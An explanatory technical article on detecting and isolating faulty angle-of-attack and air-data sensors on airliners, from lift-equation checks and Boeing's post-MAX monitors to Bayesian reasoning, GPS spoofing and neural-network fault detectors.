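A rate monitor rejects readings that change too quickly. The Ethiopian vane moved by almost 39° in three quarters of a second, or about 50° per second, which is faster than any airliner could raise its nose. But a rate monitor would have missed the Lion Air fault, because that vane turned normally with the airflow and its reading was 21° too high the whole time.

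A third type of rule uses the phase of flight. A reading of 18° may be reasonable for a slow aircraft close to a stall, but it makes no sense during a normal climb at 250 knots. To write such a rule, engineers have to work out what the vane should read.

### Calculating the angle without a vane

Engineers call this analytical redundancy: they estimate a quantity from other measurements and the laws of flight, and use the estimate to check or replace a sensor. The difference between the measured value and the estimate is the residual. For angle of attack, one estimate comes from the lift equation:

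weight × load factor = ½ρV² × S × C<sub>L</sub>

The load factor is lift divided by weight. Accelerometers measure it, and it is 1 in steady level flight. As an example, a 70-tonne airliner might be flying at 250 knots near sea level with its flaps up. Its wing area is 125 square metres, about the same as a 737's.

- The weight is 70,000 × 9.81 = 687,000 newtons.
- The speed is 128.6 metres per second, so ½ρV² = ½ × 1.225 × 128.6² = 10,130 pascals.
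- The lift coefficient is 687,000 ÷ (10,130 × 125) = 0.54.

The last step needs the wing's lift curve, which the manufacturer measures in wind tunnels and flight tests. Suppose this wing produces no lift at −2° and its lift coefficient rises by 0.09 for every degree above that. The angle of attack is then 0.54 ÷ 0.09 − 2 = 4°.

A vane reading above 25° on this aircraft is not credible. Suppose the wing's maximum lift coefficient is 1.4. To reach 25° at 250 knots, the aircraft would first have to pass through that maximum, where lift is about 2.6 times the weight, and the accelerometers would record it. The wing would then be stalled, with so much drag that the aircraft could hold that speed for at most a few seconds.

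The inputs do not have to be very accurate to rule out 25°:

| Inputs | Lift coefficient | Angle of attack |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.54 | 4.0° |
| Aircraft 10 percent heavier | 0.60 | 4.6° |
| True speed 225 knots instead of 250 | 0.67 | 5.4° |
| Load factor of 1.3 | 0.70 | 5.8° |

The method also works at altitude without a separate measurement of air density, because at moderate speeds the pitot and static pressures give ½ρV² directly. But it depends on the airspeed being roughly right. If ice has blocked the pitot tubes, a large residual may come from an airspeed error rather than a faulty vane, so the computer needs some way to weigh these explanations.

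A second estimate subtracts the climb angle from the pitch angle, so it needs neither the weight nor the lift curve. When the Ethiopian crew used the cutout switches, the nose was about 2.5° above the horizon and the aircraft was climbing at 350 feet per minute. The right-hand airspeed was 332 knots, or a true speed of about 375 knots in the thin air at that height. The climb angle was therefore about 0.5° and the angle of attack about 2°. For the 70-tonne example, the lift equation gives 1.4° at 332 knots. The left vane was reading at least 49° more than the right one.

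Rising air would make the second estimate inaccurate, because an updraught of 10 metres per second would add about 3° to the true angle at that speed. It would not affect the lift equation in the same way. The two methods have different weaknesses, so agreement between them is stronger evidence than either alone.

Small errors are much harder to catch than the ones on the 737 MAX. Suppose a vane freezes at 4° on the 70-tonne aircraft, as vanes did at Perpignan, and the aircraft then slows in level flight. The residual starts at zero. A monitor with a threshold of 3° would reject the vane at about 205 knots. One with a threshold of 8° would reject it only at about 164 knots, 8 knots above this aircraft's stalling speed. The tighter threshold gives the crew much more time but causes more false alarms.

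### Boeing's enhanced angle-of-attack system

After the accidents, Boeing engineers met for about four hours a day for six months to redesign how the 737 MAX handles angle of attack. Their system keeps the two vanes and adds five monitors, three of which Boeing describes. The first checks that the vane swings briefly to a high angle as the aircraft lifts off. The second checks that the vane returns to near zero once the aircraft has gained enough speed. The third looks for a very high reading together with a loss of heater current, which is the pattern a bird strike leaves.

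The second monitor should have caught the Lion Air vane's offset. The third closely matches the Ethiopian data, in which the reading jumped to 74.5° and the heater light came on four seconds later. This match holds whether or not a bird hit the vane.

When a monitor detects a fault, the software blocks the vane's data from reaching other systems or replaces it with a default value. The pilots' displays show "AOA FAIL" and indicate whether the fault is in the left or right vane. The monitors can identify which of two vanes is faulty, which comparing their readings alone cannot do. They also act before the data reaches the airspeed, altitude and stall-warning calculations, so they can prevent false warnings that the revised MCAS would not have prevented.

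The pilots also get a switch that turns off the stick shaker, in case a bad reading passes the monitors. Canada's regulator had required a way to turn it off because constant noise and vibration make it harder to fly safely.

US law requires the changes, specifying a "synthetic enhanced angle of attack system" and a way to shut off stall and overspeed warnings, or equivalents. "Synthetic" suggests an angle calculated from other measurements, whereas Boeing's public description covers monitors and default values. The FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025) explains the deadlines, which run from the certification of the 737-10, the longest version of the MAX. After one year, the FAA may not issue a first airworthiness certificate to any 737 MAX without the improvements. After three years, the law prohibits operating any 737 MAX without them.

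The FAA certified the 737-10 on 20 October 2026, so the deadlines fall in October 2027 and October 2029 (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*). Boeing (2026) expects to begin deliveries in the coming months. The FAA (2026) had certified the smaller 737-7 on 3 August, after requiring changes to its flight-control software, crew alerts and engine anti-ice system.

### How much the replay proves

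Boeing engineers searched several million flight records from the 737 MAX and the previous generation of 737s for every failure of an angle-of-attack sensor. One of the engineers, Jonathan Morrow, said the new monitors would have caught every one. This is useful evidence because it comes from real faults rather than guesses about how a sensor fails. Test pilots also inserted simulated faults during flights, and the monitors detected those.

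But the engineers wrote the rules knowing how the vanes had failed in two accidents, and a rule written to fit known failures will catch them. In a stricter test, the engineers would set some failures aside, write the rules without looking at them, and then replay those failures to check the rules. Boeing does not mention such a test or say how many failures the records contained. Even if the rules caught all of 100 unseen failures, their true miss rate could be as high as 3 percent, because rules with that miss rate would have about a 5 percent chance of catching all 100.

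Morrow's statement also leaves out false alarms, and Boeing's article gives no figure for them. Records of flights without faults are ideal for measuring the false alarm rate. Three million such flights without a false alarm would be strong evidence that the rate is below about one in a million.

The company that designed the monitors also ran the replay. The FAA reviewed the 737-10's design before certifying it, which is an outside check on the design but not a published repeat of the replay. The flight tests described in Boeing's *737-10 completes final certification flight* (2026) included the new system.

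The past failures of one family of aircraft may not include the next kind of fault. A vane that moves normally at take-off and freezes at 4° during the climb would pass all three monitors that Boeing describes. One of the other two monitors might catch it. If not, the second vane's reading would differ from the first's once the true angle changed, unless the second vane had also frozen.

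## How far any reasoner could identify the faulty sensor

A voting rule, a monitor, a pilot and a neural network all have to infer from the available readings which instrument is wrong. If two explanations predict exactly the same readings, those readings cannot favour either one, no matter how capable the reasoner is.

### Bayes' rule and the two vanes

Bayes' rule gives the strength of belief that an explanation deserves after new evidence. Multiply how likely the explanation was beforehand by how likely it made the evidence, then divide by the total of these products for all the explanations. In symbols,

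P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E)

where H is the explanation, or hypothesis, and E the evidence. P(H) is the prior, the probability of H before the evidence arrives. P(E | H) is the probability of the evidence if H is true.

Just after the Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX lifted off in 2019, its left angle-of-attack vane read about 75° and its right vane about 15°. If only one vane was faulty, the left is the more plausible one, because a correct left reading would put the airliner near 75°, and The Seattle Times notes that a stall is typically a risk before 20°. Both vanes could also have been wrong.

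The figures below are illustrative, not measured. Each vane has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being faulty, and the chance that both are faulty at once is 1 in 10 million. An angle near 15° is normal at this moment, while one take-off in a million reaches 75°. A faulty vane has a 1 in 20 chance of showing a reading within a few degrees of any particular value.

| Explanation | Prior | Chance of these readings | Product |
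|---|---|---|---|
| Left vane faulty, aircraft near 15° | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 20 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Right vane faulty, aircraft near 75° | 1 in 100 billion | 1 in 20 | 5 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Both vanes faulty | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 400 | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

Dividing each product by the total gives a 99.95 percent probability that only the left vane is faulty. The probability that the aircraft is at 75° is about one in a million. Even if one take-off in 1,000 reached 75°, the odds would still be 1,000 to 1 against it. The possibility that both vanes are wrong, at about 1 in 2,000, is more serious because a computer that rejects the left vane will then rely on the right one.

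The calculation has so far used only the vanes, but the aircraft's movement also does not fit an angle of attack of 75°. According to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*, the captain responded to the stick shaker by lowering the nose to 7° or 8° above the horizon. At an angle of attack of 75°, an aircraft in that attitude would be falling at about 67° below the horizontal. But Ethiopia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Preliminary Report* (2019) shows that the aircraft climbed from about 50 feet above the ground to about 400 in 15 seconds. The drag at 75° would also have slowed the aircraft sharply, but it gained speed, and two minutes later even the left display, which read low, showed about 305 knots.

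The left airspeed and altitude also differed from the right ones, but both depend on the left vane's angle. A reasoner who treated the disagreements in vane angle, airspeed and altitude as independent evidence would be counting one error three times.

Bayes' rule also compares only the explanations on the list. If the true one is missing, the probabilities of the listed explanations still add up to 100 percent, and one of them may look nearly certain. Aerospace America similarly says that designers of software that reasons with probabilities have to make sure their mathematical model includes every possible scenario, even those that have never occurred.

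### Detecting a fault and isolating it

One large residual detects a fault but cannot isolate it, because either the measurement or the prediction may be wrong. Several residuals can isolate it if each fault disturbs a different set of them.

The angle of attack, for example, can come from the vane, from the lift equation, which depends on airspeed, or from the pitch angle minus the climb angle. Comparing these three values in pairs gives three residuals:

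| What is wrong | Vane against lift equation | Vane against pitch | Lift equation against pitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vane | Large | Large | Near zero |
| Airspeed | Large | Near zero | Large |
| Pitch, or rising air | Near zero | Large | Large |

(The climb angle also depends a little on airspeed, but in level flight the effect is negligible.)

The pattern identifies a single fault, but two faults can produce the same pattern as one. If errors in airspeed and pitch both make their estimates 2° too low, the residuals are identical to those from a vane that reads 2° too high. The readings cannot distinguish these cases, but the priors favour a vane fault because one fault is usually much more likely than two.

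*Geometric Fault Identification via Mirror Descent Learning* (Taheri, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives a general condition for isolating a fault. Each fault pushes the readings, and their rates of change, in a particular direction. Engineers can isolate a fault only if no combination of the other faults pushes them in the same direction. The paper expresses this as the angle between the fault's direction and the directions the other faults can produce together, and isolation is impossible when that angle is zero. The condition applies to one operating point at a time, so a fault that can't be isolated in one state of flight may be isolable in another. The paper's example is spacecraft attitude control, and its method includes neural networks, which are subject to the same condition.

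Air-data systems in service have also failed to isolate faults. Nolan Law Group (2021) quotes Captain Jean-Michel Roy, an Airbus vice president, as saying that in some cases of unreliable airspeed, contamination left the air-data system of an A330 or A340 "not able to isolate the faulty information". Airbus developed a back-up display that calculates speed from the angle of attack and takes altitude from satellite navigation. The display uses no pressure readings, so pilots who switch to it do not have to work out which one is wrong.

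### When two faults look the same

The 70-tonne airliner from the previous section should fly level at 250 knots with an angle of attack of 4.0°. If its vane reads 4.6°, the vane may be reading 0.6° too high, or the aircraft may actually weigh 77 tonnes, which would raise its true angle to 4.6°.

Both explanations predict the same vane reading, airspeed and load factor, so by Bayes' rule these readings do not change the prior odds. A larger model or a faster computer could do no better with the same three readings. The pitch angle would help in still air, but air rising at only 1.3 metres per second would shift the pitch-based estimate by the same 0.6°.

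A change of speed can distinguish a faulty vane from extra weight. The vane's offset stays the same as the aircraft slows, but the effect of extra weight on the angle of attack grows. At 180 knots, the 70-tonne aircraft would fly at 9.6° and its faulty vane would read 10.2°. The 77-tonne aircraft would fly at 10.8°, and its working vane would read the same. The two readings differ by only 0.6°, and gusts could hide the difference for a while.

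The test is also risky, because the heavier aircraft stalls at about 163 knots and slowing to 180 leaves a margin of only 17 knots. A crew might accept that risk at a safe height, with time to prepare, but not immediately after take-off.

A much shorter test can identify a frozen vane. If the pilot pulls up gently for two seconds, so that lift is 1.2 times the weight, a working vane's reading on this aircraft should rise by about 1.2°, while a frozen vane's should not change. Pulling up is risky if the aircraft may already be close to a stall. Pushing down avoids that risk but loses height. Two seconds at a load factor of 0.8, followed by two seconds at 1.2 to level off, would lose about 26 feet. That is negligible in cruise, but the Ethiopian aircraft was only about 50 feet above the ground when its left vane failed.

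Ordinary flying provides some of these tests for free. Boeing's take-off monitor, for example, relies on the rise of the nose at lift-off.

### Error signatures

Carlos Varela, a computer scientist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, once had to identify a faulty sensor in flight. The airspeed indicator in his small Cessna showed a speed close to a stall. If he had believed it, he would have pushed the nose down and might have overstressed the airframe or come dangerously close to the ground. But his altitude, engine power, angle of attack and ground speed had not changed, and the low reading came from a frozen pitot tube.

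His research group then developed PILOTS, a programming language for checks of this kind. Imai, Chen and colleagues, in *Dynamic data-driven learning for self-healing avionics*, describe how it works. An aircraft's velocity over the ground is its velocity through the air plus the velocity of the wind. The program compares the measured ground speed with the one that this relation predicts:

e = v<sub>g</sub> − √(v<sub>a</sub>² + 2v<sub>a</sub>v<sub>w</sub> cos(α<sub>a</sub> − α<sub>w</sub>) + v<sub>w</sub>²)

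Here v<sub>g</sub>, v<sub>a</sub> and v<sub>w</sub> are the ground speed, airspeed and wind speed, and the two angles are the directions of the aircraft's motion through the air and of the wind. With a direct tailwind, e is the ground speed minus the airspeed minus the wind speed.

This single residual cannot isolate a fault by itself. The researchers therefore added assumptions about how large each kind of error would be, which they call error signatures. For an airliner that cruises at 470 knots, their program uses these:

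| Condition | Assumption | Error in knots |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Wind is at most 10 percent of airspeed | −47 to 47 |
| Blocked pitot tubes | Airspeed reads 20 to 33 percent of its true value | 221 to 517 |
| Satellite receiver failure | Ground speed reads zero | −517 to −423 |
| Both failures | Both assumptions hold | −204 to −47 |

The program chooses the signature closest to the measured error, or reports "unknown" if two fit almost equally well.

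The group tested it on 162 seconds of speed data from Air France flight 447, including the period when ice blocked its pitot tubes. In Varela's round figures, the measured airspeed fell from 480 knots to 180 while the ground speed was 490 knots and the tailwind was 10 knots. The error rose from 0 to 490 − 180 − 10 = 300 knots, well within the range for blocked tubes. The program could then estimate the true airspeed as 490 − 10 = 480 knots.

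The program identified the blockage after five seconds. When the tubes' readings recovered, about half a minute after the failure began, it immediately recognised that they had cleared. Its diagnosis was correct for 94.4 percent of the recording. The five-second delay occurred because the program had to wait for the falling airspeed to produce a large enough error, not because of computation, which took about 2.4 milliseconds per update on a laptop.

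With these ranges, the program also misses moderate faults. If a pitot tube read 100 knots too low, the program would classify the flight as normal, because 100 is closer to 47 than to 221. The test also favoured the program, because it covered a single failure, the wind was a constant taken from the forecast, and the reported result came from the best of 20 combinations of settings, all tried on the same recording.

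The researchers also tested a classifier that used Bayes' rule and learned the typical error for each condition from 30,000 simulated samples. It was correct for 91.0 percent of the recording and took up to 11 seconds to respond. Unlike the fixed signatures, it could create a new category for errors that fit no known one. But during the icing, it assigned several seconds of the pitot failure to new categories, for which it had no correction.

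The second case was Tuninter flight 1153, an ATR 72 that ran out of fuel and ditched in the Mediterranean in 2005. Sixteen of the 39 people on board died. Mechanics had installed a fuel gauge meant for a different aircraft model, and it showed 2,700 kilograms when the tanks held 550. The aircraft was therefore about 10 percent lighter than its instruments indicated.

For this case the program uses the lift equation to estimate the weight from speed, air density and angle of attack. Imai and colleagues fitted the lift curve to about 21 hours of simulated ATR 72 cruise and set an alarm for a discrepancy of more than 3.5 percent. When they inserted errors into a separate simulated flight, the program detected steady weight errors of 5 and 10 percent immediately. When the errors varied randomly, it was right 89.1 percent of the time and once took 84 seconds to respond.

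Varela concludes that the method would have been enough to alert the Tuninter pilots. The size of the error supports this, although the group used no data from the accident flight. But the program treats every other reading as correct. On the 70-tonne example aircraft, a vane error of only 0.2° would produce the same 3.5 percent discrepancy, and the program would report it as a weight error. The method also works only in steady, level flight.

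### False signals that agree

A broken sensor can often be identified because its readings disagree with the aircraft's other data. But someone who spoofs satellite navigation by transmitting false signals can make those signals agree with one another. Spoofing is harder to notice than jamming, which drowns out the real signals so that the receiver stops working.

GPS jamming and spoofing have both become common. IATA's *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), from the airlines' trade association, gives a provisional rate of 57.1 GPS signal losses per 1,000 flights in 2025, about twice the 2021 rate. That rate does not count false signals, or spoofing. RNT Foundation's *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026), a summary of an Aviation Week article, cites an EASA figure of about 6,000 spoofing incidents in 2025, a quarter of them during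 approach, and adds that the true number may be 50 times higher. RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, reported that more than 700 flights in Gulf air corridors had experienced suspected spoofing by March 2026. In the week to 25 November 2026, EASA (2026) listed 43 regions of airspace with jamming or spoofing.

Voting offers little protection against spoofing, because every satellite receiver on the aircraft picks up the same false signal. The position, ground speed and time also agree with each other, because they all come from that signal. Many aircraft use satellite positions to correct the slow drift of their inertial units, and EASA warns that spoofing can affect these combined positions. A source that looks independent may therefore contain the same error. According to IATA, false positions sometimes appear without any cockpit warning, and receivers often take more than 30 minutes to recover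 from interference.

Air data does not depend on satellites, and EASA lists an abnormal difference between ground speed and true airspeed as a symptom of spoofing. The Rensselaer program uses the same relation between the two speeds. In its own analysis, EASA also looks for consecutive positions too far apart for any aircraft to have flown between them in the time. These checks suit most of the spoofing that airliners now encounter, because it is largely aimed at military aircraft and drones and so does not match the airliner's own flight.

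A more careful spoofer could stay within such limits. If the false position moved only 20 knots faster than the aircraft, the discrepancy would look like a 20-knot error in the wind forecast, and the Rensselaer program would accept it as normal. After half an hour the position would be 10 nautical miles wrong. No analysis of airspeed, ground speed and an uncertain forecast could distinguish spoofing from a forecast error. Crews could detect the false position by taking a bearing and distance from radio beacons on the ground, which is why EASA advises them to check their position by means other than satellites.

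### When a belief justifies an action

Even a well-founded belief does not settle what a computer should do. Suppose p is the probability that a danger is real, M the harm if the computer fails to respond to a real danger, and F the harm if it responds to a false one. Acting does less harm on average when

p × M > (1 − p) × F, or p > F / (F + M)

The figures below are again only illustrative, on a scale where 100 is the loss of the aircraft.

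| Action | Harm if the danger is false (F) | Harm if a real danger gets no response (M) | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnect automatic trim from a suspect vane | 0.1 | 100 | 0.1% |
| Push the nose down at 30,000 feet for a suspected stall | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| Push the nose down at 200 feet for a suspected stall | 100 | 25 | 80% |

The last row assumes that an unnecessary push at 200 feet destroys the aircraft, and that pilots who get only a warning recover from three real stalls in four. A computer that estimates a 70 percent chance of a stall should therefore push the nose down at 30,000 feet but not at 200. This holds even if the stall turns out to be real, because the computer has to act before the stall can be confirmed.

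False terrain warnings are the opposite case. IATA says that spoofing can trigger false "pull up" calls. Suppose 95 percent of the warnings in a spoofed area are false, an unnecessary climb does 1 unit of harm, and ignoring a real warning does 100. Climbing then does less expected harm whenever the chance that the warning is real exceeds about 1 percent. Here that chance is 5 percent, so the crew should climb even though the warning is probably false. The climb has its own risk because other aircraft may be overhead, and EASA asks airlines to report rapid, uncoordinated climbs after false warnings.

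Time also affects the decision, because waiting may bring better evidence. In cruise, a computer can usually hold the pitch and engine power steady for the five seconds that the Rensselaer program needed. On an approach at 700 feet per minute, the aircraft would descend nearly 60 feet in that time.

On the Ethiopian flight, a computer would have had 76 seconds to check the left vane's reading between its jump and the first MCAS command. Very little certainty that the reading was wrong would have been enough to justify disconnecting MCAS. But the stick shaker started immediately, when the aircraft was so low that its pilots had only seconds to decide whether to lower the nose.

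## Fault detectors trained on flight data

The checks described so far depend on relations that engineers wrote down, such as the lift equation or the expected swing of a vane at take-off. A narrow learned detector instead learns such relations from recorded or simulated flights. *A Review of Fault Diagnosis Techniques Applied to Aircraft Air Data Sensors* (Lima Lopes, Travé-Massuyès and colleagues, 2024) covers more than 40 papers. Most of the methods still used physical equations, but learned ones had become popular in the previous six years.

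### A denoising autoencoder, step by step

An autoencoder is a neural network trained to compress a set of readings into fewer numbers and then rebuild the readings from them. This works only if the readings are related, so the network has to learn those relationships.

Suppose such a network receives four readings from the 70-tonne example aircraft. All its training flights are level, near sea level and in still air, so sound readings always follow the same pattern:

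| Airspeed | Vane | Pitch | Satellite ground speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 knots | 7.4° | 7.4° | 200 knots |
| 250 knots | 4.0° | 4.0° | 250 knots |
| 300 knots | 2.2° | 2.2° | 300 knots |

A single number, in effect the speed, is enough to rebuild all four readings. The network learns to do this without being given the lift equation. Training adjusts its internal numbers until the rebuilt readings match the originals.

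Now suppose the vane freezes at 4.0° and the aircraft slows from 250 knots to 200. If the network was trained only on sound readings, none of its training examples contained readings that contradict each other. It might output a compromise of about 214 knots, which spreads the vane's error over all four readings.

Denoising training prevents this. Engineers blank some of the readings in the training examples or add errors to them, then train the network to output the originals. The network has to learn to ignore a reading that doesn't fit the others and work out the correct value from them.

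| | Airspeed | Vane | Pitch | Ground speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readings | 200 knots | 4.0° | 7.4° | 200 knots |
| Rebuilt by the plain autoencoder | 214 knots | 6.2° | 6.2° | 214 knots |
| Residual | −14 knots | −2.2° | +1.2° | −14 knots |
| Rebuilt by the denoising autoencoder | 200 knots | 7.4° | 7.4° | 200 knots |
| Residual | 0 | −3.4° | 0 | 0 |

With thresholds of 3° and 20 knots, the plain autoencoder misses the fault. The denoising autoencoder flags only the vane, and its reconstructed value of 7.4° can replace the bad reading.

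Other learned detectors sort readings by fault type, so they need labelled examples of each type. An autoencoder learns the patterns in normal flight data and can flag a fault that nobody has listed. Lima Lopes and colleagues recommend this approach for air data because exposed sensors fail in ways that engineers do not predict.

### The Malta and Cranfield experiments

*AI for real-time tolerance to critical flight data errors in large aircraft* (Koopman and Zammit-Mangion, 2023) describes a single network that identifies wrong flight data and commands the flight controls. It combines a denoising autoencoder with reinforcement learning, in which a network tries out actions and training favours those that earn a higher score. In tests with a partly blocked pitot tube, in normal flight and in stalls, the network took 2.5 seconds on average to detect the failure and reconstructed the airspeed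 with a typical error of less than 6 feet per second (about 3.6 knots).

These headline figures do not include the share of faults detected or the number of false alarms. An average delay is hard to judge without both, because a detector that raised an alarm at every gust would also have a short average delay.

In *Enhanced Safety Through AI*, the same researchers, Koopman and Zammit-Mangion (2024), then trained a network to fly a simulated Airbus A320 with false angle-of-attack readings. This network, the "Angel", controls the elevator and thrust and scores mainly by approaching a target altitude and airspeed. It competes with a second network, the "Gremlin", which can shift the vane's reading by up to 10° either way and scores when the aircraft stalls. The Angel has to learn to overcome the weaknesses the Gremlin finds.

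For comparison, they trained another Angel without a Gremlin. They then put both Angels into stalls at four altitudes, with 100 runs at each altitude. They measured how long each Angel took to bring the true angle of attack below 15° and how often it reached the target airspeed.

| Vane during the test | Without Gremlin: time to get below 15° | Without Gremlin: reached airspeed | With Gremlin: time to get below 15° | With Gremlin: reached airspeed |
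|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.5 s | 100% | 10.2 s | 90% |
| Random fixed error | 0.5 s | 87% | 9.9 s | 89% |
| Reading drifts upwards | 35.8 s | 0% | 10.5 s | 91% |
| Reading drifts downwards | 35.2 s | 0% | 10.2 s | 93% |

The Angel trained without a Gremlin failed completely when the vane drifted, while the one trained with a Gremlin performed about the same however the vane behaved. It also returned to its original altitude in 75 to 82 percent of runs, compared with 16 to 32 percent for the other. So a network can learn to fly using its other inputs when one sensor is wrong.

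But with a sound vane, the Gremlin-trained Angel took about 20 times as long to get out of the stall. Its nearly constant results suggest that it had learned to rely little on the vane. The slow recovery is a serious drawback, because the vane is sound on almost every flight. The Angel also only moves the controls and does not identify the faulty sensor, so a pilot or engineer would have no diagnosis to check.

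### Invented faults and distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a learned system was trained on and those it encounters in use. The four-reading network above was trained only on data from still air. In a 50-knot headwind, an aircraft with an airspeed of 200 knots has a ground speed of 150 knots. The network would rebuild the ground speed as 200 knots and flag a working satellite receiver as faulty. Some early studies of learned airspeed estimates also failed to account for wind, according to Lima Lopes and colleagues.

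More varied training flights would fix that example. Varied faults are harder to get, because real ones are rare and researchers have to invent most of those they use. The Gremlin could shift the vane by at most 10°, but the Lion Air vane was wrong by 21° and the Ethiopian one by about 59°. The Angel's results do not show how it would have performed with either error.

Koopman and Zammit-Mangion did test one condition that never occurred in training. They moved the aircraft's centre of gravity 50 inches forwards or backwards, with the vane working properly. The Gremlin-trained Angel still got out of the stalls, but it returned to its original altitude in only 30 to 61 percent of runs, depending on the height. At 32,000 feet, it reached the target airspeed in 47 percent of runs.

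Researchers can get training data from three sources, and Lima Lopes and colleagues describe a weakness in each. Simulators supply unlimited data but often differ from real flight. Airline records are realistic, but airliners in service don't reach the limits of what they can do. Test flights do, but they cover only a few aircraft, few routes and limited weather. Researchers can add artificial faults to any of these records, but cannot guarantee that a real fault would look the same.

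Even large collections of real faults can contain few examples of some kinds. *A Heterogeneous Long-Micro Scale Cascading Architecture for General Aviation Health Management* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used 28,935 flights by a fleet of Cessna 172 light aircraft, labelled with 36 kinds of maintenance problem. The most common kinds had more than 2,000 flights each, and the rarest had fewer than 15. A detector that caught all the faults in 15 test cases could still have a true miss rate as high as 18 percent.

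Unusual flights without any fault are a separate problem. A network may have seen so few of them that it mistakes them for sensor failures. Goupil (2026), in *Enhanced Fault Detection and Diagnosis Solutions for Air Data Systems*, lists cases in which a new detector must raise no alarm. Philippe Goupil, an Airbus engineer, wrote the list for NADIR, a European research project on air-data faults that strike several sensors at once. It includes:

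- real test flights close to a stall or in one
- ten seconds with the stick fully back
- a wind that rises to 90 knots in 190 seconds
- a very long, steady cruise, to check that the detector's estimates do not slowly diverge.

One case recreates the wind from a real descent, in which a tailwind and sinking air raised the angle of attack until the aircraft's protection acted. A detector that rejected the vanes then would have removed the protection when the aircraft needed it. The list of cases applies to every kind of detector, and Goupil writes that it can't be exhaustive because there are too many combinations of weather, manoeuvre and aircraft configuration.

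### What a proof can guarantee

Mathematical proofs can cover cases that no test includes. *Data-Driven Sensor Fault Diagnosis with Proven Guarantees* (Ghanipoor, Murguia and colleagues, 2025) uses recurrent neural networks, which retain information from earlier readings. It restricts their form so that certain limits hold whatever parameter values training produces.

Each sensor gets its own network, whose output should equal the error in that sensor and stay near zero otherwise. The researchers train it on sound data with artificial errors added. They then prove two limits on how much a fault can change the output:

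change caused by faults in other sensors ≤ √(γ/q) × size of those faults

change caused by a fault in its own sensor ≤ √(β/q) × size of that fault

The designers choose β, γ and q. With γ = 1, q = 100 and β = 10,000, faults elsewhere can change the output by at most a tenth of their own size, while a fault in the network's own sensor can change it by up to ten times the fault's size. Size here means the square root of the sum of the squared values over time. The researchers also prove that the effect of each network's starting state fades, so the same readings eventually lead to the same output.

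The limit on other sensors' faults usefully restricts how strongly a network can indicate a fault in the wrong sensor. But it applies to the total over time, so a single output could still cross an alarm threshold. If another sensor is wrong by 10° for 100 readings, the size of the fault is 100, and the limit of 10 would allow an output of 10° at one moment.

The limit for a network's own sensor is only a maximum, so a network that always outputs zero would satisfy both limits and detect nothing. Ghanipoor and colleagues call a high maximum a necessary condition for sensitivity and leave finding a sufficient one to future work. For now, only training makes the network respond to its own sensor's faults.

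The proof also rests on assumptions:

- The readings stay within fixed bounds.
- The network's internal response functions never slope downwards or rise more steeply than one for one.
- The faulty flight and the sound flight compared with it are identical in everything but the faulty readings, including the control inputs, and the network starts both in the same state.

The proof limits how much a fault can change the network's output, but not what the network outputs when every sensor is working. Distribution shift can therefore still cause false alarms. For example, unfamiliar turbulence could make the network output 5° with no faulty sensor, and the guarantee would still hold.

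The researchers tested the method on a simulated road vehicle's suspension, with four sensors and faults in two of them. They built the artificial faults from waves with amplitudes of 0.01 to 0.1, and the average errors over 1,000 test cases were below 0.01. They generated the test faults with the same random recipe as the training faults, so they did not test the method on unfamiliar kinds of fault.

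Taheri and colleagues argue that no training set can represent every fault, so they let the last layer of their network keep learning from new readings during use. They prove that the network's errors eventually stay within a bound if the disturbances are bounded.

### Virtual sensors

About 80 percent of the methods in the 2024 review are virtual sensors, which use analytical redundancy to estimate what a sensor should read. A detector that only recognises abnormal readings provides no estimate to use in their place.

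Airbus is working on a learned version, described in *Data Fusion and Data-driven Estimation for Air Data Sensors Fault Diagnosis* (Lima Lopes, Través-Massuyès and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained it on about 100 hours of test flights by a single-aisle airliner. The program makes two estimates of what each air-data sensor should read, one from the current readings of other instruments and one from the recent course of the flight. It then combines both estimates with the sensor's measurement, giving the most weight to whichever of the three has the smallest expected error. The researchers demonstrated it on a simulated fault in which icing gradually makes a vane less sensitive.

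Although 100 hours is a lot of data for training a network, it is very little for measuring rare errors. A detector that raised no false alarms in another 100 hours could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as one in 33 hours.

Mersha, Dai and Hirota (2026), in *Hybrid Kalman filter and physics-informed long short-term memory network*, use equations of motion to detect faults. If one vane fails, the aircraft uses the other. If both fail, a neural network acts as a virtual sensor and estimates the angle of attack. In training, the network was penalized for missing the recorded angle and for breaking the equations. Its estimates were best when the equations counted for 15 percent of the total penalty. The researchers used flight data from a research aircraft called ATTAS and added the faults themselves.

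### Networks and Kalman filters on the same faults

The usual rival to a learned detector is a Kalman filter, which predicts the next reading from the laws of motion and then corrects the prediction with the measurement:

new estimate = prediction + gain × (measurement − prediction)

If the filter predicts 4.0°, the vane reads 5.0° and the gain is 0.25, the new estimate is 4.25°. The gain depends on the expected errors in the prediction and the measurement. A measurement that keeps differing from the prediction by more than expected suggests a fault.

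*Physics-based fault detection for aircraft angle of attack sensors* (Mersha, Dai and Hirota, 2026) tests both learned detectors and Kalman filters on the ATTAS data. According to the paper, most studies compare learned detectors only with each other, and Kalman filters only with other physics-based methods. For faults that grew steadily, the two Kalman methods raised the alarm after 0.18 and 0.20 seconds, and the learned methods after 0.4 seconds. The Kalman methods also had almost no false alarms in flights without faults. With noise added to the sensors, a recurrent network did better and had fewer false alarms.

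A difference of 0.2 seconds would rarely matter in flight, and the delays depend on how quickly the artificial error grows. False alarms matter more, because a detector makes so many decisions. At ten decisions a second, it makes 36,000 an hour, so if it raises a false alarm once in 100,000 decisions, there will be one about every three hours.

The Rensselaer group's test on Air France flight 447 also compared the two approaches directly, and the simpler method, fixed error signatures, again did slightly better than the learned classifier. Two comparisons on a few faults are not conclusive, but they give no reason to expect a network to do better when engineers already know the relevant equation.

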